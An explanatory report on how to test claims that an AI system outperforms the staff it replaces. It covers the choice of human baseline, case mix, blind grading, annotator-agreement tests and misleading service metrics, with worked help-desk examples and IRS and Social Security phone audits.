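# Evidence that an AI system outperforms the people it replaces

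## The claim and how organisations back it today

Employers have begun to give AI systems work that their staff used to do, such as answering customers, ranking patients by urgency and deciding insurance claims. This is substitution, as distinct from assistance, in which the system helps a person who still does the work. These employers often say that the system does the work at least as well as the staff did. In principle, anyone with access to both sets of results can check this claim. In practice, checking it is difficult because the system and the staff seldom handle the same cases, and because the results that are easiest to count are not always the ones that matter to the customer or the patient.

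A hypothetical online shop's help desk receives 1,000 customer contacts a day. An AI system has answered some of them since the spring, and the manager now tells the board that it "outperforms" the staff. The board cannot yet judge whether this is true, because the manager has not said which people the system outperforms, on which cases, by which outcome or over what period.

### The four parts of a complete claim

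The comparator is whatever the manager compares the system with. It could be the current staff, the best of them, staff who use an AI tool of their own, or no service at all, such as at night when nobody is on duty. A system can be far better than no service and still worse than the average employee. When the comparator is a defined group of people and someone has measured their performance on the same work, that measurement is the human baseline.

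The case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, routine and risky cases that the system and the staff each handle, can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose 700 of the day's contacts are routine questions about deliveries and passwords, and 300 are hard ones about disputed bills. The system takes 600, nearly all routine, and passes the rest to the staff.

| | AI system | Staff |
|---|---|---|
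| Routine contacts solved | 522 of 580 (90%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Hard contacts solved | 10 of 20 (50%) | 196 of 280 (70%) |
| All contacts solved | 532 of 600 (88.7%) | 310 of 400 (77.5%) |

A manager who reads only the bottom row sees the system leading by eleven points, but the staff do better on both routine and hard contacts. If each handled all 1,000 contacts at its current success rate for each type, the staff would solve 875 and the system 780. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise even when everyone at the desk is honest, because the system passes hard cases to the staff, as its designers probably intended.

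"Solved" also has to be defined by something observable. Many desks would use a proxy measure, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. The number of closed chats is a proxy for the number of solved problems, but it also includes chats where the customer gave up. Graders who score individual decisions also need a reference answer, the judgement they treat as correct. For a refund request, it might be the decision of a senior employee who has read the whole file. If the graders use the staff's own past decisions instead, every departure from them counts as an error, so the system cannot score higher than the staff even where it is right.

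The period of the comparison matters because the workload, the AI system and the staff can all change. A fortnight in a quiet season leaves out the weeks when billing disputes pile up. The supplier may replace the underlying model in the autumn, and new recruits improve with practice.

A complete version of the manager's claim might be that, over the twelve weeks from 1 March, the system solved a larger share of delivery and billing contacts than the desk's current staff did on the same mix. Here, "solved" means that the customer did not return about the same problem within seven days. This claim is less impressive than "outperforms", but the board could check whether it is true.

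### Cheaper, capable and better

The manager's word also tends to cover claims that need quite different evidence, such as the claim that the system is cheaper. Suppose a contact costs £6 when staff handle it and £2 when the system does. At the rates above, if each handled all 1,000 contacts, the staff would cost £6.86 per problem solved and the system £2.56. The system would be much cheaper, but it would leave 95 more customers a day with their problem unsolved. An employer may have good reasons to accept that trade, but the manager made a different claim to the board.

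The saving is not guaranteed either. About one in five organisations in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reported that the running costs of AI had begun to limit their use of it, and only 37% reported any contribution from AI to earnings. Returns look even lower in customer service, where a survey by the research and advisory firm Gartner found that just 4% of organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI ROI falls short for customer service*). That result depends on how much they expected, so the others may still have saved money, but less than they had hoped.

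Another claim is that the system can do the task, which organisations usually support with a demonstration or a set of test cases. A system that correctly answers 95 of 100 prepared billing questions can answer billing questions, but the staff might have scored 90 or 99, and real customers often leave out relevant facts. Only the claim that the system gives better results than the people did requires a human baseline, and a board, a patient or a regulator is likely to take "outperforms" to mean exactly that.

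### What is known of how employers decide

Public announcements may cite only the volume of work an AI system handles. Salesforce, which sells business software, cut its customer support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, credited AI agents with handling "millions of conversations", as CX Dive reported. That count shows how much work the system took on, but not how many customers got what they needed or whether that share rose or fell. Some employers have gone further and assume AI can do the work unless a manager shows otherwise. In 2025 the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify told teams that they would get new staff only if they could "demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI", according to HR Dive.

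The best recent figures on customer service come from Gartner's survey of 275 service and support leaders in July and August 2026. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported in November that 21% of them said their organisation had reduced its number of human agents because of AI. The average reduction in those organisations was 16.7% of the workforce over the previous 18 months, or ten jobs on a desk of 60. The share had hardly changed from October 2025, when Gartner (2025) put it at 20% among 321 leaders. The respondents run these departments, so they know what happened to staffing, but they are reporting on their own decisions, and Gartner sells advice to executives like them.

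How departments shrink may be as informative as how much they shrink. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents into other business units, while only 20% used forced reductions. When a department shrinks because nobody fills its vacancies, the organisation may never have to produce evidence that the AI system outperforms the people it replaces.

Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, warns in the same article against cuts based on "expected AI value rather than demonstrated results". Her colleague Emily Potosky advises leaders to compare generative AI with ordinary automation and human-led approaches, and to test it under real operating conditions before deciding on headcount. The published results do not show how many organisations follow this advice.

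Some evidence suggests that many organisations do not back the claim that their AI system outperforms the staff it replaces. Harvard Business Review polled more than 1,000 executives in December 2025, and over 600 said they had made layoffs in anticipation of what AI would be able to do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*. A further 29% had slowed hiring for the same reason. Only 2% had made large layoffs because of AI they had already put to use. The 2% covers only large layoffs, so the contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks, and executives who acted "in anticipation" may still have had a promising pilot. Even so, nobody can have compared the staff's results with those of a system that was not yet doing the work.

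A March 2026 report from the Return on AI Institute probably draws on the same survey, since it too covers about 1,000 executives worldwide (1,006) and cuts made ahead of results. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet* summarises the report's finding that many companies go from pilot to deployment with no consistent way of tracking outcomes. Among organisations that had put AI into production without assessing the results, 18% said they got a great deal of value from it, compared with 44% of those that measured results after implementation. Scaled Agile, which promotes its own model for adopting AI, sponsored the work. It is also unclear whether measurement leads to better results, because firms with good results have more reason to measure them.

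Budgets may also bring the decision forward. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) describes another Gartner study, in which 54% of businesses with at least $250 million in annual revenue planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and reductions in sales, general and administrative staff. Savings from AI already in use were a source of funds for 4%. Where staff cuts pay for the system, they are likely to come before it has produced any results.

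All this evidence is indirect. There seems to be no survey that asks employers whether they compared the AI system with their staff before they cut jobs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It surveyed developers of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and asked whether they had compared their agent with a non-agentic solution, which could be existing software or people. Of those with an agent in production or on trial, 38.7% had. Another 26% said no alternative existed, which leaves roughly a third who thought one might exist but had made no formal comparison. The sample was small (the percentages fit 12 of 31 respondents), and the question did not cover job cuts, which developers do not decide on anyway.

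Interviews in the same study suggest that comparisons often focus on speed. Teams commonly measured total time to completion, and some told Pan and colleagues that their agents beat human baselines tenfold, meaning in speed. One team found it hard to compare its agent with the human resources process it was replacing, because that process mixed people and software. Companies that make AI products may also do little testing. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 such companies, in which 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria and 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products.

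### Regret and rehiring

Press coverage of failed attempts to replace workers with AI relies heavily on surveys of employers who changed their minds. The most detailed, Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), surveyed 600 human resources professionals in February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous twelve months. Only 8.4% said that their AI-driven restructuring had delivered what was promised and that they would do the same again. While 21.4% said that AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, 66.1% said that this had worked for some roles and not for others. More than a third (35.6%) had rehired for over half of the roles they had cut.

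Careerminds sells outplacement services for dismissed workers and a planning product for employers considering cuts, which the report recommends at the end. At least one of the report's headings overstates its data. The heading is that 75% of organisations found the redundancies cost more than they saved, but the figures beneath it show that 30.9% lost money and 42.4% broke even. The sample also excludes employers that brought in AI and laid nobody off, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for employers in general.

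Other counts of reversals vary with the denominator. The staffing company Robert Half surveyed some 2,000 hiring managers. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) puts the share of surveyed companies rehiring for the same roles at about 29%. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) puts it at 32% of the companies that had cut jobs because of AI, and includes similar roles. In Gartner's survey of service leaders, 7% had rehired after earlier reductions and 11% planned to. The 7% could mean that a third of the 21% who had cut staff because of AI have reversed course, but only if every rehiring followed a cut of that kind. An organisation that took back one person also counts the same as one that took back a hundred. Other figures are forecasts. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, and Gartner (2026)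 predicted in October that 30% of the employees whom AI replaced would return by 2029.

None of these surveys measures whether the AI did the work worse. Suppose the invented desk dismisses half its staff, contacts then rise from 1,000 to 1,400 a day, and the manager rehires. The system may still have matched the staff on every contact it took. The manager may also rehire because the people who left knew things that the remaining work required, or because checking the system took more hours than planned, as 54.6% of the Careerminds respondents found. Layoffs can also damage the work of those who stay. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) link AI layoffs to worse employee sentiment towards AI, and in their data that sentiment is among the strongest predictors of a firm's productivity with AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts because calls to its staff had risen when it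 expected them to fall, and Klarna, the payments company, resumed hiring people after its chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far.

An employer can also be satisfied with the change, and rehire nobody, when performance has fallen. The service may now solve 780 problems a day where it used to solve 875, but if the desk never recorded the earlier figure, the manager has no baseline to reveal the drop.

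## Choosing the human baseline and grading both sides

The manager of the hypothetical help desk can't claim that the AI system outperforms the staff until someone has measured the staff's performance, preferably before more of them leave. The choice of which people to measure can decide the result.

### Whose work to measure

Suppose the desk has twenty employees, and each handles a test batch with the usual mix of 70% routine and 30% hard contacts. They solve 87.5% on average, and the AI system solves 78%, as before. The manager also has figures for an outsourced team that has bid for the work, and for employees who use an AI tool to draft their replies.

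| Human baseline | Contacts solved | Lead of the AI system (78%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five newest recruits | 74% | +4 points |
| Outsourced team | 76% | +2 points |
| All twenty employees | 87.5% | −9.5 points |
| Ten employees in the middle | 90% | −12 points |
| Employees using the AI tool | 91% | −13 points |
| Five best employees | 96% | −18 points |

The system is the same in every row, yet the manager could truthfully tell the board that it beats human agents by four points or trails them by 18.

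The most natural baseline for a claim about replacement is the people whose work the system would take over, weighted by how much of the work each of them does. If the system would replace the whole desk, the baseline is the average of current staff. If the employer plans only to stop hiring, the baseline is the recruits who would otherwise have joined. A recruit who solves 74% of contacts in the first month may solve 90% a year later, so a system that beats today's recruits could still do worse than the same people over the time they would have stayed. The outsourced team matters only if the employer would otherwise give it the work. The five best employees matter most if the desk sends them its hardest disputes, because a system that takes over those disputes has to handle them as well as those employees do.

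The top employees' scores also partly reflect luck. If all twenty employees were equally good and solved 90% of contacts in the long run, the top scorer on a batch of 200 would probably still reach about 94%. The manager can avoid this by picking the best employees on one batch and measuring them on another.

### Equal conditions

Researchers who test language models ran into these problems well before most employers did. By the early 2020s, specialised systems had overtaken the human score on several well-known tests, and some researchers called the results superhuman. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from. Models have improved enormously since then, but the faults the researchers found in how people were measured could recur in any workplace test.

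Much of their evidence comes from SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which the human baseline had fallen to eighth place. On almost all of these tasks, the systems answered the full test while people answered only a sample, sometimes as small as 3% of it. A small random sample doesn't favor either side, but it gives an imprecise score. On BoolQ, the best system scored 92.4% and people scored 89%, a gap of 3.4 points, but a score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way.

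Incentives varied too. People earned $3.60 an hour on one task and $23.75 an hour on six others. On another task, where pay was undisclosed, people got 18.2% of simple two-way questions wrong, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay partly explains such results. For SQuAD, a reading test, the researchers advised workers to complete five questions in two minutes.

Combining human answers can also raise the baseline. Many of the human scores in SuperGLUE came from a majority vote of five people. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. A customer who contacts the help desk gets one employee, so a vote of five would set the baseline too high there, though it would be right for work that a panel does.

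Equal conditions mean that both sides have the same time, tools, information and reasons to do well. This can conflict with measuring people as they normally work. Suppose the AI system receives a customer's full account history at once, while an employee has to search three databases during the call. Giving both the same prepared file tests which makes better use of the information, while letting each work as usual tests which gives customers better results. Supporting a claim about replacement requires the second test, including the usual interruptions, transfers and help from colleagues. The first is still useful because it may show that most of the system's lead comes from the file, which the employer could also give to the staff.

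Readers can judge such choices only if testers report them, and testers often don't. In 2025, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred human baselines in AI evaluations, argued that such baselines needed more rigour and transparency, and drew up a checklist for reporting them. A later audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covered 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images. Of these reports, 49 included a human baseline. Only one of the 49 stated a time limit for the people tested, and only one gave their screen resolution.

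*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, lists what testers should report about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions, the resources available and any differences from the AI's test. Testers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. Declerck and colleagues would add hourly pay, training and each person's answers, so that others can recalculate the baseline. An employer could record all of this on a page or two.

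### When the measured baseline is poor

Current staff may turn out to perform badly. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration audits the US tax agency, the IRS. For its report *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls from early 2025 and found that staff had failed to give proper service on 52 of them, or 26%. They took 100 calls from each of two departments, although one had received far more calls. Weighting by call volume raises the figure to about 28%. The estimates are rough, with a 95% range of about 21% to 48% for the busier department.

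An AI system that mishandled 20% of the same calls would serve callers better than the staff did, though critics might judge it unfit by comparing it with a perfect employee. It would still fail one caller in five, so outperforming a poor baseline does not make it good enough. IRS managers blamed some of the problems on gaps in training and high staff turnover, so a comparison with better-trained staff is also worth testing.

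The result also depends heavily on what the auditors count. Of the 200 callers, 14 received inaccurate information and seven met with discourtesy, so the staff scored 93% on accuracy and 96.5% on courtesy. They scored only 74% on service as a whole. An AI system that was accurate on 90% of calls and gave proper service on 80% would do worse than the staff on accuracy but better on overall service. Accounting Today's *Most IRS phone reps are polite and professional, says TIGTA* reports that an earlier TIGTA review of 831 calls looked only at professionalism and found unprofessional behaviour on 11%.

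The telephone system may be responsible for some faults. The largest group in the 2026 audit was 22 calls that ended early or never reached the promised department. Eight of these dropped, and IRS managers told TIGTA that technical faults could be one reason. Callers suffer whatever the cause, but an AI system on the same lines might drop the same calls, so a fair baseline records such faults separately. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reported that TIGTA was still urging the IRS that month to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its automated collection chat applications.

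### Blind grading and agreement between graders

Graders should not know whether a reply came from a person or the AI. A grader who distrusts AI may mark its replies down, and one who chose the system may mark them up. Removing names is not enough, because AI replies often have a recognisable length and polish. The desk can also put all replies in one format, delete the timestamps and shuffle the order. It can then ask graders to guess the source of each reply. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

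The graders also have to agree with one another. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most replies are good. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of replies and agree on 80% of them. If each had passed 80% at random, they would have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With graders this inconsistent, a lead of a few points for either side is weak evidence until the graders have clearer instructions or many more replies to grade.

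Using the staff's own decisions as the reference answers can bias the result further. Suppose an employee gets 90 of 100 claims right, while the AI system gets 95 right and makes its errors on different claims. If the employee's decisions are the reference, the employee scores 100% and the system scores 85% despite being more accurate. The bias can also favour a system trained on the employee's past decisions, which might copy all ten errors and score 100% while getting only 90 claims right.

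Even a carefully made answer key contains errors. In a question about what changes an object's motion, Declerck and colleagues found that the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A person can't predict such an error, but a system trained on similar data may have learned the pattern behind it.

The safest reference is usually a fact that emerges later, such as whether the customer had paid the bill. Often there is no such fact, or it emerges only for cases that someone decided a certain way (the problem of selective labels). The next best reference is probably a panel of senior people who read the whole file and decide before they see the AI's or the staff's answer. If a panel isn't possible, evaluators can try two statistical methods that use disagreements among the staff.

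### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of people. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the remaining people. It needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 shared examples.

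Suppose that three employees, Ana, Ben and Cara, and the AI system each decide whether to pay or refuse the same 100 refund requests. The manager first leaves Ana out and compares her decisions and the system's with Ben's and Cara's. With only two possible answers, Ana does better than the system only where all three employees agree and the system differs, which happens on 12 requests. The system does better where it agrees with both Ben and Cara and Ana differs, which happens on 8. They tie on the other 80, and a tie counts for both. The system is therefore at least as good as Ana on 88 requests, and Ana is at least as good as the system on 92. The manager then repeats the comparison, leaving out Ben and then Cara.

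| Person left out | System at least as good | Person at least as good | p-value, allowance of 0.15 | p-value, no allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88 | 92 | 0.008 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 88 | 87 | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| Cara | 88 | 99 | 0.12 | over 0.99 |

The allowance, ε, is there because the system is cheaper and quicker than a person. With ε at 0.15, the system may trail a person by up to 15 points and still count as an acceptable substitute. To test whether the shortfall is reliably smaller than that, the manager scores each request as 1 if the person did better, −1 if the system did and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is t = (d − ε) / (s / √n), where d is the average score, s its standard deviation and n the number of requests. For Ana, d is 0.04 and s is 0.448, so t is (0.04 − 0.15) / 0.0448, or about −2.5. The p-value is 0.008, so a result this favourable to the system would be rare if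 it really trailed her by 15 points.

Three comparisons give the system three chances to pass by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply a correction. Here it sets limits of about 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The system meets the limits for Ben and Ana but not for Cara, so it has "won" against two of the three people. It passes because that is more than the required half.

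The system passed even though it agreed with Ana's colleagues less often than she did. With no allowance, it would not have beaten any of them. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance, ε, to zero when the question is whether a model outperforms people, so passing with an allowance of 0.15 gives a manager evidence that the system is close enough for its price, but no evidence that it is better.

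The choice of allowance, ε, had a large effect in Calderon and colleagues' experiments, which covered six models and ten datasets. The four models tested at different values of ε passed on almost every dataset when it was above 0.3 and failed on all but one when it was below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for casual online workers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. An employer who followed this advice would allow the largest shortfall where the staff are most expert, which may suit researchers who label data but is harder to defend to a patient. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, so newer ones would probably pass more often.

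Two other results from the same experiments apply to most workplaces. The models judged the colours of skin lesions well but struggled with their shapes, so one overall pass can hide a failure on part of the job. In another dataset, people had given the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, and a weak model passed for consistency largely because it gave top marks about as often. At a claims office that pays 89% of claims, a system that paid every claim would agree with the staff 89% of the time.

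The test is also easier to pass when the human annotators are weak. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose poor annotators on purpose, and they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. Even with good annotators, the test measures agreement with colleagues. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks like this, the best possible system under the test always gives the majority's answer. If Ana, Ben and Cara all wrongly refuse a refund, a system that correctly pays it loses a point against each of them.

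### Bounds on accuracy without a perfect reference answer

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) address this weakness in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. They estimate the highest accuracy the people could have, given how often they disagree with one another, and the lowest accuracy the system could have.

Two people who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement limits how often they can be right. If each is right with probability a, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, they are both right on at least a² of the cases. Their rate of agreement is then at least a², so a can be no higher than the square root of that rate. In the refund example, suppose Ana and Ben agree on 75 requests, Ana and Cara on 87, and Ben and Cara on 82. The average is 81.3%, and its square root is 90.2%, so the three employees are right about 90% of the time at most. This approximation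 improves with more people. A more cautious formula also counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which gives a limit of 93.6%.

The system's lower limit is its rate of agreement with a combined human answer, such as the majority vote. It matches the majority on 82 requests, so it should be right at least 82% of the time. The staff's accuracy could be as high as 90%, so the method can't certify that the system is better. It doesn't show that the system is worse either, because both figures are only limits.

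To clear even the cautious limit, the system would have to match the majority on at least 94 requests, and 100 requests are too few to rule out luck. By the formulas of Xu and colleagues, even perfect agreement with the majority would guarantee less than 20% confidence that the system beats the average employee. In one of their own cases, a 10,000-item test of whether one sentence follows from another, a system matched the combined human answer on 91.9% of items. The approximate limit for people was 87.9%, and the confidence was above 99.9%. In another, a 1,821-item test of sentiment in film reviews, a different system matched on 97.1% against a limit of 93.9%, but the confidence was only 62%.

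The limit for the system depends on a demanding assumption. Where the combined human answer is wrong, the system must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, it has to be right on more than half of the cases that the majority gets wrong. A system trained on the staff's past decisions may well fail this condition because it has learned the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that their assumptions held on simple pictures, where people and models picked out the most common colour or shape and the right answer was known, but they still advise users to obtain some true answers for their own task. An employer can learn from a few dozen true answers whether the bounds are credible, and may not need the bounds if several hundred are available.

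### Scores with no human work beside them

Grades of AI work can look like a comparison with people even when nobody has graded any human work. A widely cited example is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected about 60,000 ratings of AI answers to more than 12,000 short work assignments, based on a US government list of occupational tasks. The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and used a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant minimally sufficient without edits, 8 meant as good as an average worker's answer and 9 meant better than that. Across 41 models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9.

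The raters scored only AI answers, and no employee did the same assignments. The "average worker" in the scale was whoever each rater had in mind. Some human answers would also fall below the average, so 49.7% doesn't mean that AI matches people about half the time. The models would be close behind people if 55% of human answers had scored at least 8, but far behind if 85% had. The IRS calls suggest that an imagined worker may be better than a real one, since few people would guess that staff mishandle a quarter of calls. If so, AI would do better in a comparison with real workers than it does on this scale.

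Raters did not know that the answers came from AI, which reduces prejudice, but other parts of the design also limit what the scores show about replacement. Every assignment came with all the necessary information in about 150 words, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. The study left out work that involved opening files or going back and forth with a customer, and it included only tasks where GPT-4 had estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present their results as a measure of what AI can do, which the study does provide on a very large scale. The models date from 2023 to August 2025, and the best of them were improving quickly, so current models would probably score higher.

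Adding a human baseline would have been fairly simple. Experienced workers could have answered a sample of the assignments within the same word limit, and the raters could have graded those answers without knowing whether a person or the AI wrote them. Mertens and colleagues name GDPval, a test by Patwardhan and colleagues that compares AI output with human work in 44 occupations, as the closest earlier work.

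### People working with AI as the comparator

All these methods compare AI with people who work without it, which some researchers think is the wrong comparison. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that testing AI alone against people alone pushes developers towards replacing workers. They would rather ask how much more people can achieve with AI. Haupt and Brynjolfsson make a similar case in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together.

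An employer can accept the practical part of this argument without sharing the wider concern. Suppose the supplier improves the help desk's system until it solves 89% of contacts. It beats the current staff, who solve 87.5%, but not the employees with the drafting tool, who solve 91%. If the manager had tested only unaided staff, he or she would have credited the system with gains that the staff could have made with similar technology. If most of the staff already use such a tool, the current staff are the people working with AI, and testing them without it would understate their performance.

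Adding AI does not always improve human work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a pattern in which teams of people and AI do poorly at making judgements and better at creating things. Studies reviewed by Kulveit and colleagues also had mixed results. In one, people and AI together appraised medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. In another, experts who let a model write the first draft did worse, apparently because they stayed too close to it. A third found that a more accurate model can make a team less effective if people can't tell when to trust it. Many of these findings come from older models, and better models may make adding AI more or less helpful. The employer therefore has to measure how its own staff perform with the tool they would use, after enough practice to use it well.

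The main objection is that a good result for people with AI does not settle whether to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests of AI alone answer a different question, and they cite self-driving cars as a case that needs such tests. An employer who plans to remove the staff needs to know how the system performs without them. The employer might also reasonably accept fewer solved problems for a large enough saving. If the aided employees had solved only 88%, there would have to be some reason to keep them other than the share of contacts solved.

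The manager can cover both questions by testing three arrangements on the same mix of cases: the staff as they work now, the staff with the AI tool, and the system alone. *CentaurEval* (2025) uses a similar design to compare people, AI, and people with AI on programming problems. Kulveit and colleagues propose a trial on real software faults that would also measure how well people work without AI afterwards. That measurement matters to an employer who expects the remaining staff to take over whenever the system fails.

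## Outcome measures that hide a loss of quality

Blind grading takes time, so help desks usually track service through proxy measures that their software records automatically. Some of these can improve while customers get worse service. The decline is more likely to be missed when an AI system replaces staff, because an employee usually notices when a customer leaves without an answer.

### Containment, deflection and resolution

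Managers and suppliers often use the terms containment, deflection and resolution loosely. The containment rate is the share of contacts that begin and end in an automated channel without reaching a person. Deflection means steering a contact away from staff, for example to a web page. Resolution means solving the customer's problem.

Suppose another online shop sends all of its 1,000 daily contacts to an AI system first. In 800 of them the customer never reaches a person, so the containment rate is 80%. But 200 of those customers give up, and another 150 return about the same problem within a week. So the system resolves only 450 contacts, or 45%.

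Making the service worse can even raise the containment rate. Suppose the shop's employees solve 180 of the 200 contacts that reach them, which brings the shop's total to 630 solved. The shop then hides the button for reaching a person, and 60 customers who would have used it give up instead. Containment rises to 86%. The employees solve 90% of the remaining 140 contacts, or 126, so the shop's total falls to 576.

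A low containment rate isn't always a failure either. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent watchdog inside the IRS, reports that about 23.4 million callers to the agency's line for individual tax returns went to a voicebot (an automated system that callers talk to) in fiscal 2025, and that 62% of them transferred to an employee. If the voicebot quickly sent those callers to the right employee, it may have served them well. Some of the other 38% presumably got an answer and some hung up, but the IRS's main measure of automated service does not show whether a call solved the caller's problem.

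Some suppliers also count a case as resolved when the customer stops replying. Intercom, which sells an AI customer service agent called Fin, has charged its clients for each resolution. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on its forum, Intercom told the user bosbeest that a resolution means the customer "gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help". Another forum user pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that this includes people who stop responding. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer reopens the same conversation, but phoning the next day does not count as reopening it.

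Under a newer pricing model, Intercom charges for "outcomes", which it counts when Fin completes an action the client set it up to perform, even if the workflow includes a human agent. The count may be a fair basis for billing, but an employer who uses it as evidence that Fin outperforms the staff would need to know how much of the work people did.

### Surveys of the people who got through

Suppose the shop sends a survey only to the 200 customers who reached an employee. If everyone replies, 90% say that the shop solved their problem, although it solved the problem in only 63% of all contacts. After the shop hides the button, the survey still shows 90%.

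Many customers also ignore surveys. If only 40 of the 200 reply and 36 of them are satisfied, the score is again 90%. The 160 who did not reply could all be unhappy or all be happy, so the true share is between 18% (36 of 200) and 98% (196 of 200). Neither extreme is likely, but the score is reliable only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Missing replies can distort a comparison in either direction. For example, customers might stay on the line to praise a helpful employee but close a chat window without rating a helpful AI system.

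Several IRS bots ask users whether the information was useful. From January to August 2025, 80% of the replies about the main chatbot were negative, as were 49% and 60% of the replies about two voicebots that track refunds and amended returns. Annoyed users may be more likely to answer, so the chatbot may have failed fewer than 80% of its users, but the figure is bad enough to justify finding out how many.

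The IRS also surveys people after calls with its employees, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service reports in *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* that this misses many of the calls that went wrong. It suggests inviting callers at the start of the call to take the survey and leave contact details, so that people whose calls drop can still answer.

Unhappy customers can disappear from later surveys too. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If the others do stay away, the remaining users are increasingly those the chatbot suits, and its score can rise even if the chatbot does not improve.

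### The Social Security telephone audit

Even accurate figures can mislead. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits and runs a national phone line. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) recalculated the line's monthly figures for fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025, and concluded that the published figures were accurate and that the service had improved. The line served 68 million callers, 65% more than in the previous year. The agency's headline measure, the average speed of answer, fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September.

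The growth came from automation, which includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025, or roughly 31 million more over the year. The total number of callers served rose by about 27 million, so employees seem to have served about 4 million fewer. The comparison is rough because the auditors did not check the 2024 data, and because until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response, so one call could count several times.

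| How the call ended, fiscal 2025 | Calls | Share | Could the caller take the post-call survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% | No |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% | Yes |
| The caller or the agency abandoned it | 23 million | 25% | No |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% | No |

Among callers who answered the survey, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. That figure covers at most the 35% of calls that an employee handled. The agency gathered opinions on automation through a general form on its website, so it had no comparable figure for the 35 million automated calls.

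About 25 million calls ended without any service. Some callers hung up, after average waits of 22 to 38 minutes depending on the month. Others missed the agency's return call or got a busy message. Some never got a callback because the agency cancels all outstanding requests at the end of each day.

The average speed of answer leaves out all the time these callers spent waiting. It also leaves out the wait for a callback, because it counts a caller who accepts the first callback offer as having waited zero minutes. SSA employees spoke to 23.8 million people through callbacks and to 9.3 million who stayed on hold. Callbacks took an average of 109 minutes to arrive, and Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* puts the average time on hold at 59 minutes. Weighting these two figures by the number of callers gives an average wait of about 95 minutes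 to speak to an employee, compared with an average speed of answer of 15 minutes for the year.

The agency's method is reasonably defensible, because waiting an hour for a callback is much less of a nuisance than spending an hour on hold. Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, told lawmakers that "we measure it the same way every industry does", according to an article on the website of Rep. Larson's office. The usual definition of the measure is the total waiting time of answered calls divided by their number, which does not specify how to count a callback.

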